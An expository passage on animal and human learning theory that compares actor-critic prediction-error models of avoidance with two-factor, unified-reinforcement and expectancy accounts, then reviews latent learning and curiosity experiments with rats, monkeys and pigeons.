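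## Can a single learning rule replace the two factors?

A shock rate can affect a rat's behaviour only if something in the rat, when it presses the lever, reflects what has usually followed such moments. Machine learning researchers use a quantity like this called value, the total future reward that a learner predicts from its present situation. If a shock counts as a negative reward, a situation that usually leads to shock has a negative value even while nothing painful is happening.

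### Learning from a difference

A learner can build up values by checking each prediction against what comes next. In the models that Niv and Schoenbaum (2008) review, learning depends on the prediction error, the gap between what the learner expected and what it observes. The usual formula is

d = r + gV(next) − V(now)

Here d is the prediction error, and r is the reward the learner receives as it moves from one situation to the next. If nothing arrives, r is zero, and if something unpleasant does, r is negative. V(now) is the value of the situation the learner is leaving, and V(next) is the value of the one it enters. The discount factor, g, is a number from 0 to 1 that makes later rewards count for less, unless g is 1.

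A positive d means things went better than predicted, and a negative d means they went worse. The learner then corrects its old prediction by a fraction of this error, and that fraction is called the learning rate.

Suppose a dog hears a buzzer and then gets a shock. The shock counts as −1, g is 1 and the learning rate is 0.1. The buzzer's value starts at 0, so the first shock produces an error of −1 and the value falls to −0.1. The second shock is slightly less surprising, so the error is −0.9 and the value falls to −0.19. After about 15 shocks, the value is close to −0.8. This arithmetic describes Mowrer's first factor, the classical conditioning of fear.

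### The actor and the critic

Values predict shocks but do not select a response. The actor-critic model, which Andrew Barto, Richard Sutton and Charles Anderson published in an early form in 1983, adds an actor to select one. The critic stores the value of each situation, while the actor stores a preference for each response in each situation. The stronger the preference, the more likely the response. After every response, the same error adjusts both the value of the situation and the preference for that response.

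Suppose the buzzer has a value of −0.8 and the dog jumps to the other side of the box, which has a value of 0. No shock comes, and no food either, so r is 0:

d = 0 + 1 × 0 − (−0.8) = +0.8

With a learning rate of 0.1, the buzzer's value rises from −0.8 to −0.72. If the actor has the same learning rate, the preference for jumping rises by 0.08. The next jump produces a slightly smaller error, and so on:

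| Jump | Prediction error | Value of the buzzer afterwards | Preference for jumping afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | −0.72 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.72 | −0.65 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.31 | −0.28 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 0.11 | −0.10 | 0.70 |
| 50 | 0.005 | −0.004 | 0.80 |

With equal learning rates, the preference for jumping grows by exactly as much as the fear shrinks. By the fiftieth jump almost no fear remains, but the preference is at its strongest, so the dog keeps jumping without being afraid.

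### Unrewarded but not disappointed

Mowrer's theory and the actor-critic model explain the start of avoidance in much the same way, but they differ on what happens once the fear has worn off. According to the traditional reasoning described in *Is Avoiding an Aversive Outcome Rewarding?*, the dog should soon stop jumping because it no longer gets any explicit reinforcement.

In the actor-critic model, a response weakens only when the outcome is worse than predicted, so a lack of reward is not enough to weaken it. A calm dog that jumps predicts nothing bad and gets nothing bad, so the prediction error is zero and its preference for jumping does not change. This explains why the practised dogs kept jumping while they looked calm, and why the rats' avoidance stayed strong while their fear of the signal declined. Unlike Mowrer's theory, the model can explain continued avoidance without any remaining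 fear.

The model can also explain why rats learned to cross a box when crossing prevented the shock but left the warning signal on. A situation can include anything the animal detects, so "signal on, just crossed" can have a different value from "signal on, not yet crossed". A tone that marks safety can distinguish situations in the same way.

In the worked example, the reward r is 0 on every jump. *Absence of “Warm-Up” during Active Avoidance Learning in a Rat Model* makes the general point that changes in predicted reward or punishment can drive learning when no explicit reward or punishment arrives. The dog learns from the difference between two predictions, so it may be a mistake to look for an event that rewarded it.

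The arithmetic is another reason to distrust the question. Suppose we score a shock as 0 and a trial without shock as +1, instead of −1 and 0. If the dog's predictions also rise by 1, the buzzer's value is now 0.2, not −0.8. A successful jump gives an error of 1 + 0 − 0.2, which is still 0.8. The dog learns the same things on both scales, although the missing shock counts as a reward only on the new one.

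The explanation still depends on rewards, however. Shocks gave the buzzer its negative value, and a dog that had never been shocked would start with a value of 0 and learn nothing from jumping. The error is also no easier to observe than relief. The learning rule adjusts values by the error, but the dog need not notice it, and an experimenter has to calculate it from the dog's history of shocks and an assumed learning rate. Used this way, the error is an intervening variable in MacCorquodale and Meehl's sense. It becomes a hypothetical construct when someone claims that a signal in the dog's brain carries it, as many neuroscientists believe the chemical dopamine does.

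### How the jumping eventually stops

With no penalty for jumping, the simulated animal in the simple version of the model jumps for ever. Moutoussis, Bentall and colleagues (2008), in *A temporal difference account of avoidance learning*, developed a version in which it eventually stops. They divided the warning period into a series of moments, each with its own value, and gave the jump a small penalty.

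Moutoussis, Shahar and colleagues (2018), in *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies*, describe the behaviour that the model had to match. Rodents saw a light and about ten seconds later got a shock they could not escape. Then the shocks were turned off, and from the same trial onwards the rodents could cross to a safe compartment. Over the next 20 trials they crossed sooner and sooner, although staying would have done them no harm. They kept avoiding for many more trials, but after 270 they were staying in the first compartment past the time when the shock used to come.

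In the model, an animal that crosses as soon as the light appears never reaches the later moments of the warning period, so those moments keep their negative values. Suppose the value of the light's first moment has recovered to about 0, while a later moment still has a value of −0.8. An animal that lingers until the later moment gets an error of −0.8, which weakens its preference for lingering even though no shock has come. If it then crosses, the error is +0.8, and the later moment becomes a little less frightening.

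At a learning rate of 0.1, about 20 such lapses would bring the later moment's value from −0.8 to −0.1. This would take about 400 trials if the animal lingered once in every 20. Once the later moments' values are close to zero, the penalty for jumping begins to matter. If that penalty is 0.05, the light's value settles near −0.05. Staying put then produces an error of +0.05, so the animal slowly comes to prefer it.

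A therapist who prevents the avoidance response makes every trial a lapse, so learning that might have taken 400 trials could take 20. Therapists treat obsessive-compulsive disorder this way, by having patients enter a feared situation without their usual precautions. Moutoussis and colleagues found in their simulations that the treatment only had to reduce the negative values enough for the learner to start lingering and learn the rest by experience.

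The model matches the rodents better than it matches patients. Many people's avoidance does not fade like this, and it may grow without any further harm. Moutoussis and colleagues give the example of Susie, who avoided coffee shops because she feared that people would mock her clothes. Let p be her belief that a coffee shop is safe, and q the chance that she would leave an unsafe one unharmed. After one harmless visit, Bayes' rule gives

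new belief that it is safe = p / (p + q(1 − p))

If p is 0.2 and q is 0.5, one harmless visit raises her belief to 0.33 and a second raises it to 0.5. As long as p is above zero and q is below one, her belief can only rise. Avoidance can slow this change by keeping her from visiting, but it cannot explain why her fear would increase.

Moutoussis and colleagues propose that some people treat a harmless visit as a near miss. Susie might conclude that she was almost mocked, which would strengthen her fear, much as a gambler who needs a six may feel encouraged by a five. They suggest an experiment in which people narrowly escape losing money, but report no results. Until someone runs it, the near miss is another event that observers cannot see, and a theorist could assume one after any harmless outcome.

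### Situations that only the animal can detect

The model works well when a light or a buzzer marks the situation. In Sidman's procedure, nothing in the box changes before the shock, so a modeller has to define the situations. They can be defined by the time since the last press, which gives a quantitative version of Anger's theory of elapsed time. "Two seconds since the last press" might have a value near zero and "eighteen seconds since the last press" a strongly negative one. Pressing at eighteen seconds returns the rat to a situation with a value near zero, which produces a positive error.

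Herrnstein and Hineline's random shocks make elapsed time useless, but the model can still cope. The rat needs two situations, "shocked since my last press" (a 0.3 chance of a shock every two seconds) and "pressed since my last shock" (a 0.1 chance). Count each shock as −1 and discount the future by a tenth every two seconds (g = 0.9). For a rat that never presses, the value is

−0.3 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = −3

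For a rat that presses once and then does nothing more, the value just after the press is about −1.95. If the press is too quick for discounting to matter, it produces an error of a little over +1.

This partly explains how a rat could respond to a shock rate without counting shocks or storing a list of intervals. Each shock, and each two-second period without one, adjusts a value slightly, and after many adjustments the value reflects the rate. The value changes at the moment of the press, as Thorndike's law requires, and also reflects the longer run, as Herrnstein wanted.

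But the rat has to remember whether it has pressed since the last shock, because nothing else distinguishes the two situations, and nobody can observe this memory. The old complaint about irremovable warning signals therefore applies to a modeller who chooses the situations after seeing the results. If time since the last shock does not fit the data, the modeller can try the number of recent presses instead.

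A modeller can answer the complaint by fixing the situations beforehand and predicting something new. *Using signals associated with safety in avoidance learning* reports an actor-critic model of rats that pressed a lever to avoid shock, with a signal during the safe interval between trials. Omitting the signal could make females, but not males, give up avoidance sooner. The critic's inputs included internal as well as external stimuli, and the model reproduced the sex difference with changes to only two parameters. A model with two adjustable parameters and internal stimuli can fit many results. However, this one also predicted that the difference would depend on the length of the interval and on the length and timing of the signal. An experimenter can vary all three to test whether the prediction is wrong.

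### One process for both kinds of conditioning

The actor-critic model trains values and preferences with the same error but keeps them separate, so a defender of Mowrer could fairly call it a modern two-factor theory. In 1993 John Donahoe, José Burgos and David Palmer proposed a more thorough unification, the unified reinforcement principle, which derives classical and operant conditioning from the same process.

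Donahoe (2014), in *Evocation of Behavioral Change by the Reinforcer is the Critical Event*, argues that Pavlov's and Skinner's procedures do not differ at the moment food arrives. Pavlov's dog has just heard a metronome, but it was also doing something, such as turning its head. Skinner's rat has just pressed a lever, but it was also seeing or hearing something. Both animals have therefore had a stimulus, made a response and received food. The procedures have different effects only because of what stays the same from one trial to the next, which is the metronome for the dog, whose movements vary, and the lever press for the rat.

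Donahoe thinks that reinforcement happens when an event evokes a change in behaviour. Food makes the dog salivate, and this change strengthens the connection between the metronome and salivation. The idea appeals to behaviourists because an experimenter can often measure the change.

It also explains blocking, which Kamin reported in the late 1960s. If a buzzer already predicts a shock and an experimenter adds a light to the buzzer, the animal learns little about the light, although the light comes just before the shock every time. In Donahoe's account, the animal is already reacting to the buzzer, so the shock evokes no further change. In the prediction-error account, the buzzer already has a value of −1, so the error is −1 − (−1) = 0. Blocking therefore does not help us choose between the two accounts.

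In an experiment that comes closer to testing Donahoe's idea, Donahoe and Vegas used a liquid that made animals swallow. Swallowing began several tenths of a second after the liquid arrived and lasted several seconds, so a signal could come after the liquid but still before or during the swallowing. Animals learned about the signal whenever it preceded or overlapped the swallowing, whatever its timing relative to the liquid. This suggests that the reaction matters more for learning than the stimulus that causes it.

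Other animals have learned while a drug prevented their muscles from moving, so the reaction cannot be essential. Donahoe replies that natural selection favoured the brain processes behind learning because they usually accompanied changes in behaviour, and that they can now operate without such changes. This is plausible, but it moves the critical event from the animal's visible behaviour to its brain, which makes the principle less appealing to anyone who wanted an observable reinforcer.

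Donahoe and his colleagues built computer networks that follow the principle. *Accordance of the Unified Theory of Reinforcement’s Model of Behavior* (Calvin, 2012) describes one with layers of simple units that lead from stimuli to responses. Two other units detect changes in activity from one step to the next. Active connections strengthen if the change exceeds a threshold and weaken otherwise.

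Calvin tested such networks on an equation that Herrnstein had fitted to animals working for unpredictable rewards:

R = kr / (r + rₑ)

R is the rate of responding, r is the rate of reward, and k and rₑ are constants. If k is 100 responses a minute and rₑ is 20 rewards an hour, an animal that earns 20 rewards an hour should respond 50 times a minute, and one that earns 60 should respond 75 times. Calvin let the networks evolve over generations, selecting those that collected many rewards with few wasted responses. A later form of the equation, with an added exponent, accounted for 99.7 per cent of the variation in the networks' behaviour, although the remaining errors were not random. He had not selected the networks for fitting the equation, which makes the result more impressive. The principle can therefore produce this pattern, but as Calvin points out, only tests on living animals can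 show whether they learn this way.

Three years later, Calvin and McDowell (2015), in *Unified-theory-of-reinforcement neural networks do not simulate the blocking effect*, challenged one of the theory's best-known successes, its simulation of blocking. Burgos and Donahoe (2016) replied in *Unified principle of reinforcement in a neural-network model* with a simulation that they said did produce blocking. The two pairs disagreed partly about which pattern of connections a network should have. If blocking depends on that pattern, the principle alone does not predict it.

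Avoidance is a harder case for the unified principle. When a dog jumps in time, no shock arrives to evoke a change. The end of the buzzer might evoke one, such as a slower heartbeat, but a practised dog is already calm. In Calvin's description, connections weaken unless activity changes enough, so calm jumps should gradually undo the habit. In the actor-critic model, calm jumps leave the habit unchanged. A supporter of the unified principle would have to find a change that follows each successful jump, and then show that preventing that change stops the jumping.

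*Safety out of control* describes evidence that animals given drugs that block one type of dopamine receptor can still learn that a signal predicts shock, but are worse at learning the avoidance response. An actor-critic theorist can say that the drugs disable the actor but not the critic. This evidence doesn't refute Donahoe's principle, because he allows the brain mechanisms for the two procedures to differ in part. The drugs also make animals freeze more after a shock, which could stop them from making a response that they would otherwise have learned.

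### Expecting no shock

Seligman and Johnston's expectancy theory explains avoidance without a reinforcer. Suppose a dog prefers not to be shocked, and expects a shock with probability 0.9 if it stays and 0 if it jumps. Each successful jump confirms the second estimate and doesn't change the first, so the dog can keep jumping indefinitely even though nothing strengthens the jump.

The theories differ in what they imply about a calm, practised animal, and in the evidence that would embarrass them:

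| Theory | What keeps the animal jumping? | What would count against the theory? |
|---|---|---|
| Two-factor theory | A fall in fear, however small | Steady jumping with no fear left, on a measure chosen beforehand |
| Actor-critic model | A preference that no bad surprise has weakened | Avoidance that changes as soon as the animal finds out elsewhere that the shock is milder |
| Unified reinforcement principle | A change that each successful jump evokes | Continued jumping where no such change occurs |
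| Expectancy theory | The expectation of a shock if it stays | Steady avoidance in someone who does not expect a shock |

Rats avoided less after receiving shocks under morphine, which counts against the actor-critic model. A basic critic stores only a value for the warning, not the outcome it predicts, so that value could not have changed until the rat met the warning again and found that something less unpleasant followed.

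People can also avoid things that have never led to harm. Krypotos and colleagues describe an experiment by Augustson and Dougher, who taught people to sort eight symbols into two arbitrary groups. One symbol from the first group then came before shocks, and one from the second group did not. The participants could prevent shocks by pressing a button. They also pressed more for the other members of the first group than for members of the second, although none of these had come before a shock. A critic that stored a separate value for each symbol would have given these other symbols a value of zero. The model could explain the result if it treated the whole group as one situation, but that grouping would itself need to be explained.

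Susie's treatment is a similar case from ordinary life. She stood out of sight outside a coffee shop for an hour and recorded what the customers wore. Most were dressed casually, and she said that this alone gave her the courage to start going in. She had not yet entered a coffee shop, so no pleasant visit could have reinforced going in.

Like relief, an expectation explains nothing if the only evidence for it is the jumping. People can report what they expect, but Moutoussis and colleagues use "effective belief" for whatever belief would lead a person to behave as they do, whether or not the person can report it. If a patient sincerely says that lifts are safe but still takes the stairs, we could say the patient has an effective belief that lifts are dangerous. This only redescribes the behaviour unless the theory also specifies how such beliefs change, and so predicts what the patient will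 do after ten uneventful rides.

Avoidance can also continue without a reportable expectation. The people who were quicker to move away from a dangerous shape, even without electrodes, presumably knew that no shock could come. This hardly refutes the theory, but it suggests that part of avoidance does not depend on an up-to-date expectation.

Experimenters now often find evidence for both kinds of control. *Model-based and model-free pain avoidance learning* reports that two systems can govern avoidance in people. A model-based system predicts what each action will lead to, much like Seligman and Johnston's animal. A model-free system uses stored values, as the basic actor-critic model does, and cannot adjust to a changed outcome until it has new experience. The results suggest that control passes to whichever system has been more reliable, and that it shifts more readily when people are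 avoiding pain than when they are seeking rewards. Combining the two systems explains more than either theory alone, but the combined theory is harder to refute because a theorist can attribute a surprising response to the other system. Experimenters therefore need to specify in advance when control will shift.

### One rule, more than one system

Some behaviour under threat does not seem to depend on its consequences. *Safety out of control* describes squirrel monkeys that pulled at a restraining leash when they were shocked. Pulling made the next shock come sooner, yet the monkeys could not stop. An actor trained by prediction errors should have learned to keep still, because each pull led to something worse. The monkeys' pulling looks like one of the ready-made defences that Bolles had in mind.

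Lloyd and Dayan (2019), in *Pavlovian-instrumental interactions in active avoidance*, reached a similar conclusion by modelling an experiment with both rewards and shocks. Learning from consequences was enough to explain the animals that avoided shocks well. To explain the poor avoiders, Lloyd and Dayan had to add classically conditioned reactions that interfered with avoidance.

The 2025 paper *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* builds this division into its model, which combines a fear system with an instrumental system. The fear system learns how much punishment to expect in each situation and pushes the learner to withdraw, regardless of what withdrawing achieves. The instrumental system learns the rewards and punishments that follow each action. Both learn from prediction errors, and a weight sets how much each influences the choice. The weight is fixed in one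 version of the model, while in another it varies with a running average of the size of recent errors, so the influence of fear depends on how surprising recent events have been.

In this model, one learning rule is enough, but the learner must learn more than one quantity. Mowrer was right to distinguish learning that a situation is dangerous from learning what to do about it, though he didn't need to treat them as different kinds of learning. The fear system can also make the learner withdraw directly, without any reward for withdrawing, whereas the critic in the worked example affects behaviour only by training the actor.

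Neither system fully explains why control over shocks matters. Dogs given inescapable shocks are later slow to avoid shocks in a new place, even when they can. A simple actor-critic model with separate values for the new place would learn from scratch there. The dogs seem to carry over something more general, perhaps a prediction that trying is useless. *Safety out of control* identifies this as a gap in actor-critic accounts and adds that even defining control is difficult.

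The model predicts that errors shrink with practice, since the fiftieth safe jump is much less surprising than the first. *The Neural Basis of Avoidance Learning and Its Relation to Safety Processing*, a 2026 brain-imaging study, reports a similar decline in brain activity. Several regions were more active when people successfully avoided an unpleasant event early in learning than when they did so later, including the caudate nucleus, which helps to select actions, and part of the midbrain that contains dopamine-producing cells. But activity also declined in areas that process vision, so people may have paid less attention as the task became familiar. An experimenter could test between these explanations by making avoidance fail occasionally late in the session. The next success should then produce a larger error than the one before the failure. Comparing this response with the response to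 equally rare but harmless surprises would show whether attention alone explains it.

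## Do animals learn when the experimenter gives no reward?

Hungry rats seem to learn a good deal in a maze where they have never eaten and there is no food. A simulated rat using a basic actor-critic model would learn nothing there, however long it explored. Every place in the maze starts with a value of 0 and the simulated rat receives a reward of 0 wherever it goes, so every prediction error is 0 + g × 0 − 0 = 0.

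### An empty food box

In 1929 the psychologist Hugh Blodgett ran hungry rats once a day through a maze of six T-shaped units. At each junction, one turn led onward and the other led into a blind alley. One group found food at the end every day, while a second found an empty box for six days and food on the seventh. *Aprendizaje sin reforzamiento* (Croake, 1973) reports that the second group entered as many blind alleys on the seventh day as on the first. After finding the food, these rats almost immediately made as few errors as the rats fed there every day. A third group first found food on the third day, and its errors also fell sharply.

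In 1930, Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik published a longer version with 14 junctions. One group of rats found food every day, and its errors fell steadily. According to Macmillan's *Latent Learning*, another group, which never found food, made many errors while wandering about. A third group found food only from the eleventh day. Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze* reports that on the twelfth day these rats did as well as the rats fed every day.

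The one meal on the eleventh day could hardly have taught these rats the route. They took many wrong turns before they reached the food that day, so the food followed wrong turns as well as right ones. The rats that were fed there every day had needed many meals to do as well.

Tolman concluded that the rats had learned the maze's layout while the box was empty but had no reason to hurry until it held food. In his view, reward affects how an animal uses its knowledge but isn't needed to acquire it. Psychologists call this latent learning because it doesn't show in behaviour until the animal has a reason to use it. Ormrod (2008) draws the usual conclusion that reinforcement may matter less to learning than behaviourists had suggested.

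Tolman called what the rats had learned a cognitive map. Nobody can see the map, but Delmore (2025) argues in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* that Tolman was not abandoning behaviourism by proposing it. Delmore reads Tolman's 1948 article on maps as part of a dispute among behaviourists. Tolman's opponents also used quantities that nobody could see.

### How a small reward could hide

Hull thought that learning requires a reward. His later theory, as *The Nature of Reinforcement & Its Effects On Acquisition* presents it, can be reduced to two equations if we leave out fatigue and inhibition:

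H = 1 − 10^(−iN)

E = D × K × H

H is habit strength, N is the number of rewarded trials, and i is the animal's learning speed, which Hull once measured at 0.0305. E is the strength of the tendency to respond. D is the animal's drive, such as hunger, and K is the incentive, which increases with the size of the reward.

Suppose that D is 1, that a meal has a K of 1, and that merely getting out of the maze has a K of 0.1. After ten days without food, a rat has an H of 0.50, so on the eleventh day its tendency to take the correct route is only 0.05. It then finds the food. On the twelfth day H is 0.54 and K is 1, so the tendency is 0.54. A rat that has eaten there every day has also had 11 rewarded trials, so its tendency is 0.54 too. The equations reproduce both the sudden improvement and the tie between the groups. (The values of K are made up, but any small value for getting out gives a similar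 result.)

This works because H does not depend on the size of the reward. Hull's earlier equation for habit strength included the amount of reinforcement, but by 1952 he had dropped that term. Under the later version, a trivial reward builds a habit as fast as a meal does, and the habit stays hidden until the incentive rises. But with no reward, N stays at 0 and the rat learns nothing, so Hull's followers needed to find some small reward in the empty maze.

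Textbooks often omit this reply. In *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, Jensen (2006) reviewed 48 introductory textbooks and objected to the persistent claims that the experiments proved reinforcement unnecessary and that no behavioural theory could explain them. Hull's arithmetic supports the objection to the second claim. Jensen also considers it wrong to say that Skinner thought learning requires reinforcement.

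The obvious candidate for the hidden reward is the end of the run, when the experimenter lifted the rat out of the food box and took it back to its cage, where it was safe and would later eat. In 1951, MacCorquodale and Meehl suggested that getting out of a blind alley had also been reinforcing. In a copy of Blodgett's maze, hungry rats that had explored for two days without a food reward tended to avoid the blind alleys on their way to the end.

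### Taking away the way out

Leaving the maze through the food box might itself be a reward. To control for this, Buxton (1940) let rats spend three nights in a maze of 12 T-shaped units, putting them in and taking them out at various points. He then made them hungry, gave each one a few bites in the food box, and placed the rat at the start. Croake reports that the rats that had explored the maze were better able to find their way to the food. Leaving the maze could not have taught them this route, because they had left from many different places.

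The effect of handling is harder to rule out, because rats used to human hands are calmer and may therefore run better. In 1946 Karn and Porter compared rats that had explored a maze with rats they had only handled and rats they had both handled and confined in a space like the start box. Exploration seemed to help more, but the difference was not statistically significant.

In 1949, Seward used a different method to test what rats had learned. His rats explored a T-shaped maze for half an hour a day for three days. On the fourth day, he let each rat back into the maze briefly, then put it directly into one of the two end boxes, where it found food, and then moved it to the start. Most chose the side where they had just eaten. Rats that had not explored the maze chose at about chance level.

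If exploring or being handled was itself pleasant, that reward would have strengthened left and right turns about equally, because nothing distinguished the two sides until the rat ate. A reward during exploration, observable or not, therefore cannot by itself explain why a rat fed on the left went left. The food had not rewarded a turn either, because the rat had never run to it. The rat had to combine what it knew about the maze with what it had just learned about the box.

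Seward tested which cues the rats were using. When he made either the cues inside the maze or those in the surrounding room unusable, the rats could no longer find the correct side. This is evidence against the conditioned reinforcement explanation that the meal made the box attractive and the rats simply approached things that looked like it, because they should then have managed without the room cues.

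Tolman and Gleitman used shock to make a similar point in the same year. Their rats found food equally often in both end boxes of a T-shaped maze. The experimenters then carried the boxes to another room, where each rat ate in one and received a shock in the other. Two hours later, with the boxes back in place, 22 of the 25 rats turned away from the side where the shock box stood, although no rat had ever received a shock for turning that way.

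These results are strong evidence against the idea that rewards work only by strengthening the turns that came before them. They do not show that a rat would learn a layout without any reward, because Tolman and Gleitman's rats ate in the maze and Seward's may have enjoyed exploring it. A theorist can still claim that some satisfaction is necessary for the memory to form, but this satisfaction does not determine which way the rat goes.

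The evidence for latent learning also varies with the procedure. For experiments with free exploration, Croake lists nine positive reports and two negative, although the positive reports include Karn and Porter's non-significant result. For experiments in which hungry or thirsty rats ran in a maze and experimenters later changed what the rats needed, he lists six positive reports and eleven negative. Two attempts to repeat Blodgett's experiment failed.

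Croake suggests that most of the failures occurred because the experimenters used dry food where Blodgett had used wet mash, the boxes looked too alike, or the rats were too thirsty to notice food. These suggestions are sensible, and some have support. In Walker's experiment, thirsty rats ran the maze for a week after the water had been removed. When he then made them hungry, they did choose the side with food. But explaining each failure this way after the fact is much like assuming, whenever rats learn, that something must have rewarded them.

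Newer experiments can separate learning from running a route. In *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks* (2025), Zhong and colleagues let mice run through virtual corridors with patterned walls. Some mice got water in certain corridors, while others saw the same walls and got none. Most of the changes in the brain's visual areas appeared in both groups. In a further experiment, mice with unrewarded experience of the patterns later learned a task with water more quickly than mice that had practised in corridors with simpler patterns, so getting used to the apparatus does not easily explain the difference. The mice may have found the walls interesting, but the water was not necessary for much of what they learned.

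### Working for a view

In latent learning, animals seem to learn without working for anything, but animals will also work hard at tasks that meet no bodily need. In work published in 1950, Harry Harlow gave rhesus monkeys mechanical puzzles made of pins, hooks and hasps. Taking a puzzle apart released no food and opened no door, yet the monkeys learned to solve the puzzles and kept working at them for hours.

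When Harlow, Margaret Harlow and Donald Meyer hid food inside a puzzle that monkeys already knew how to open, the monkeys did worse, because they went for the food and disrupted the sequence they had learned. Before that, they do not seem to have been working at the puzzle for food they had learned to expect inside it.

Robert Butler, who worked with Harlow, shut monkeys in a box with two small doors, each marked with a coloured card. If a monkey pushed the door with the correct colour, it could look out into the laboratory for half a minute. The other door was locked. In results published in 1953, the monkeys learned to choose the correct colour with the view as their only reward. Both the experimenter and the monkey could observe the view, and the dispute was over what made it rewarding.

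Butler later varied what the monkeys could see through the window. They opened it more often for another monkey or a moving toy train than for an empty chamber, so relief from a dull box was not the whole reward. A display of food attracted them less than the train did. That is hard to explain if sights become rewarding only by being paired with food, since the monkeys had seen food before eating it all their lives.

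In 1955 George Kish reported that mice touched a bar more often when each touch turned on a dim light. The light might have just made the mice more active, so that they bumped into the bar more often. An experimenter can check this by adding a second bar that does nothing. If the light only makes a mouse more active, the mouse should touch both bars more, but if the light is a reinforcer, the mouse should prefer the bar that turns it on.

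A preference would still not show why the light is rewarding. Turning a light off can also reinforce lever pressing, and saying that rats like light in one experiment and darkness in another would not explain either result. Meehl looked for an explanation in the rats' living conditions. He knew of no experiment on this but said that he would be surprised if rats kept in darkness or in extremely bright cages responded to the light going off as other rats did. If a change of lighting is rewarding because of what the animal has been missing, its living conditions should predict which change it will work for. If light is instead a conditioned reinforcer, animals fed only in the dark from birth should find it less rewarding than animals that have always eaten in the light do.

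### Paying to know

Monkeys also work for information about rewards they cannot change. Ethan Bromberg-Martin and Okihide Hikosaka (2009) let two thirsty monkeys choose between two coloured targets on a screen. Whichever target a monkey chose, it had an equal chance of getting a large or a small drink a few seconds later. One target led to a symbol that showed which drink was coming, and the other to a symbol picked at random. The monkeys came to prefer the informative target, although choosing it brought them no more water. They also preferred to get the information sooner.

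The symbol for a large drink may have become a conditioned reinforcer because it had been paired with a large drink, but the informative target led just as often to the symbol for a small drink. If a large drink is worth 1 and a small one 0, ignoring the delay, the informative target led to a symbol worth 1 half of the time and a symbol worth 0 the other half, for an average of 0.5. Each of the random symbols was also worth 0.5. If the monkeys had learned only these average values, they should have been indifferent between the targets.

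Some animals accept less food or water in exchange for learning sooner whether they will get any. Jessica Stagner and Thomas Zentall (2010) gave pigeons a choice between two options. On 20 per cent of trials, the first option led to a colour that was always followed by food, and on the rest it led to a colour that never was. The second option led to colours that were followed by food half of the time. Choosing the first option 100 times would bring about 20 meals and choosing the second 100 times would bring about 50, but the pigeons strongly preferred the first. In an experiment by Blanchard, Hayden and Bromberg-Martin (2015), monkeys gave up some water to learn early whether they had won a gamble.

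We could say that the pigeon is curious, or that good news is a powerful conditioned reinforcer and bad news does little to cancel it. A pigeon that largely ignored the bad colour would compare a colour worth 1 with colours worth 0.5, and so would make this mistake.

The two explanations make different predictions about a colour that means "no food". It removes as much uncertainty as a colour that means "food", so a curious pigeon should work for either. In 1972 Dinsmoor, Browne and Lawrence let pigeons peck a key to find out whether food was currently available. The pigeons kept pecking when the key could produce only the "food" colour, but not when it could produce only the "no food" colour. This fits conditioned reinforcement much better than general curiosity.

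Monkeys may differ from pigeons here. Wang and Hayden (2019), in *Monkeys are curious about counterfactual outcomes*, let monkeys choose between gambles and, for some options, then showed them what the rejected gamble would have yielded. The monkeys gave up juice to see this, and were willing to give up more juice for more information. Because the information was about a drink they were not going to get, it did not predict a reward and could not easily have been reinforcing as a sign of one. An appetite for information explains this result better than conditioned reinforcement does, although a monkey might have learned elsewhere that knowing what it has missed is useful.

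### A new drive for every finding

Harlow attributed the puzzle solving to a manipulation drive, and Butler attributed the window opening to a motive for visual exploration. By the same reasoning, one could attribute a drive for light to the mouse, a drive for darkness to the rat and a drive for information to the pigeon. Psychologists never agreed on how many drives there were. *Reward and Punishment* lists some that they proposed in addition to hunger, thirst and sex, including curiosity, habitat preference, freedom, sleep and aggression.

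If a psychologist infers a drive to look through windows only from a monkey's opening one, explaining the behaviour by that drive is again circular. A theorist can also add another untested drive whenever an animal does something surprising, so no result can show that the list of drives is wrong.

Other psychologists recognised only hunger, thirst and sex as drives. *Reward and Punishment* describes how they explained exploration by saying that animals explored because exploring had previously led to food, water or a mate. This shorter list of drives did not always produce better explanations. Any adult animal has at some time found food after looking around, so the same explanation could be given for any adult animal that explores. To test it, an experimenter would have to raise animals whose exploring had never led to food and see whether they still explored.

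Theorists can invent rewards for people as easily as for animals. In some of Thorndike's experiments, people repeated a response more often after a meaningless click than after hearing "Wrong". Thorndike and his colleagues argued that people were free to interpret the click as approval, and so rewarded themselves. Thorndike, who by then doubted that punishment weakens a response, did not conclude that "Wrong" had done so. Postman (1947), in *Present Status of the Law of Effect*, thought that the appeal to self-reward came dangerously close to begging the question. People may have rewarded themselves, but the argument included this reward only because the theory required one.

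Hunger counts as a drive because the number of hours a rat has gone without food predicts how hard it will work for a pellet. In 1957 Butler tested curiosity in a similar way, keeping monkeys in a closed box for different lengths of time before they could open a window. Up to about four hours, longer confinement made them open it more often. So the time a monkey has gone without anything to see can predict how hard it will work for a view. But confinement also deprives a monkey of company and movement, so a control group should be confined for just as long with plenty to look at.

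The explanations can be compared by changing one thing at a time:

| Explanation | What an experimenter can change | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Learning needs no reward | Let the animal explore places that are equally rewarding, then feed it in one of them | It goes to that place, although no reward had favoured the route |
| Curiosity is the reward | Deprive the animal of new sights, or show it the same sight until it is familiar | It works harder after deprivation and less for the familiar sight |
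| A conditioned reinforcer is the reward | Stop pairing the sight or sound with food | It gradually stops working for the sight or sound |

More than one of these explanations can be true of the same animal. Curiosity may lead a rat down a corridor for the first time, and the rat may then learn about the corridor without any reward. This would also explain why experimenters have found it so hard to remove every reward from a maze. A rat with no motive would stay in the start box, so experimenters couldn't test what it would have learned by exploring.

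Curiosity needs a more exact definition than "whatever makes animals explore". It could mean a preference for what is new, for what is uncertain, or for what the animal is getting better at predicting. Programmers who give a machine a curiosity reward have to choose, because they must write a formula for it. A screen of random flickering dots would help to separate these meanings, because the next pattern is always uncertain and watching never makes it easier to predict. A monkey that likes uncertainty should keep opening a window to see the screen, while a monkey that likes getting better at predicting should soon prefer a toy train whose complicated route it can learn.

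## Can a reward inside the brain be measured?

Curiosity, relief and a child's satisfaction at sounding like an adult are supposed to happen inside the learner. If they are events in the brain, an experimenter might be able to record or even produce them, without inferring them from the behaviour they are meant to explain.

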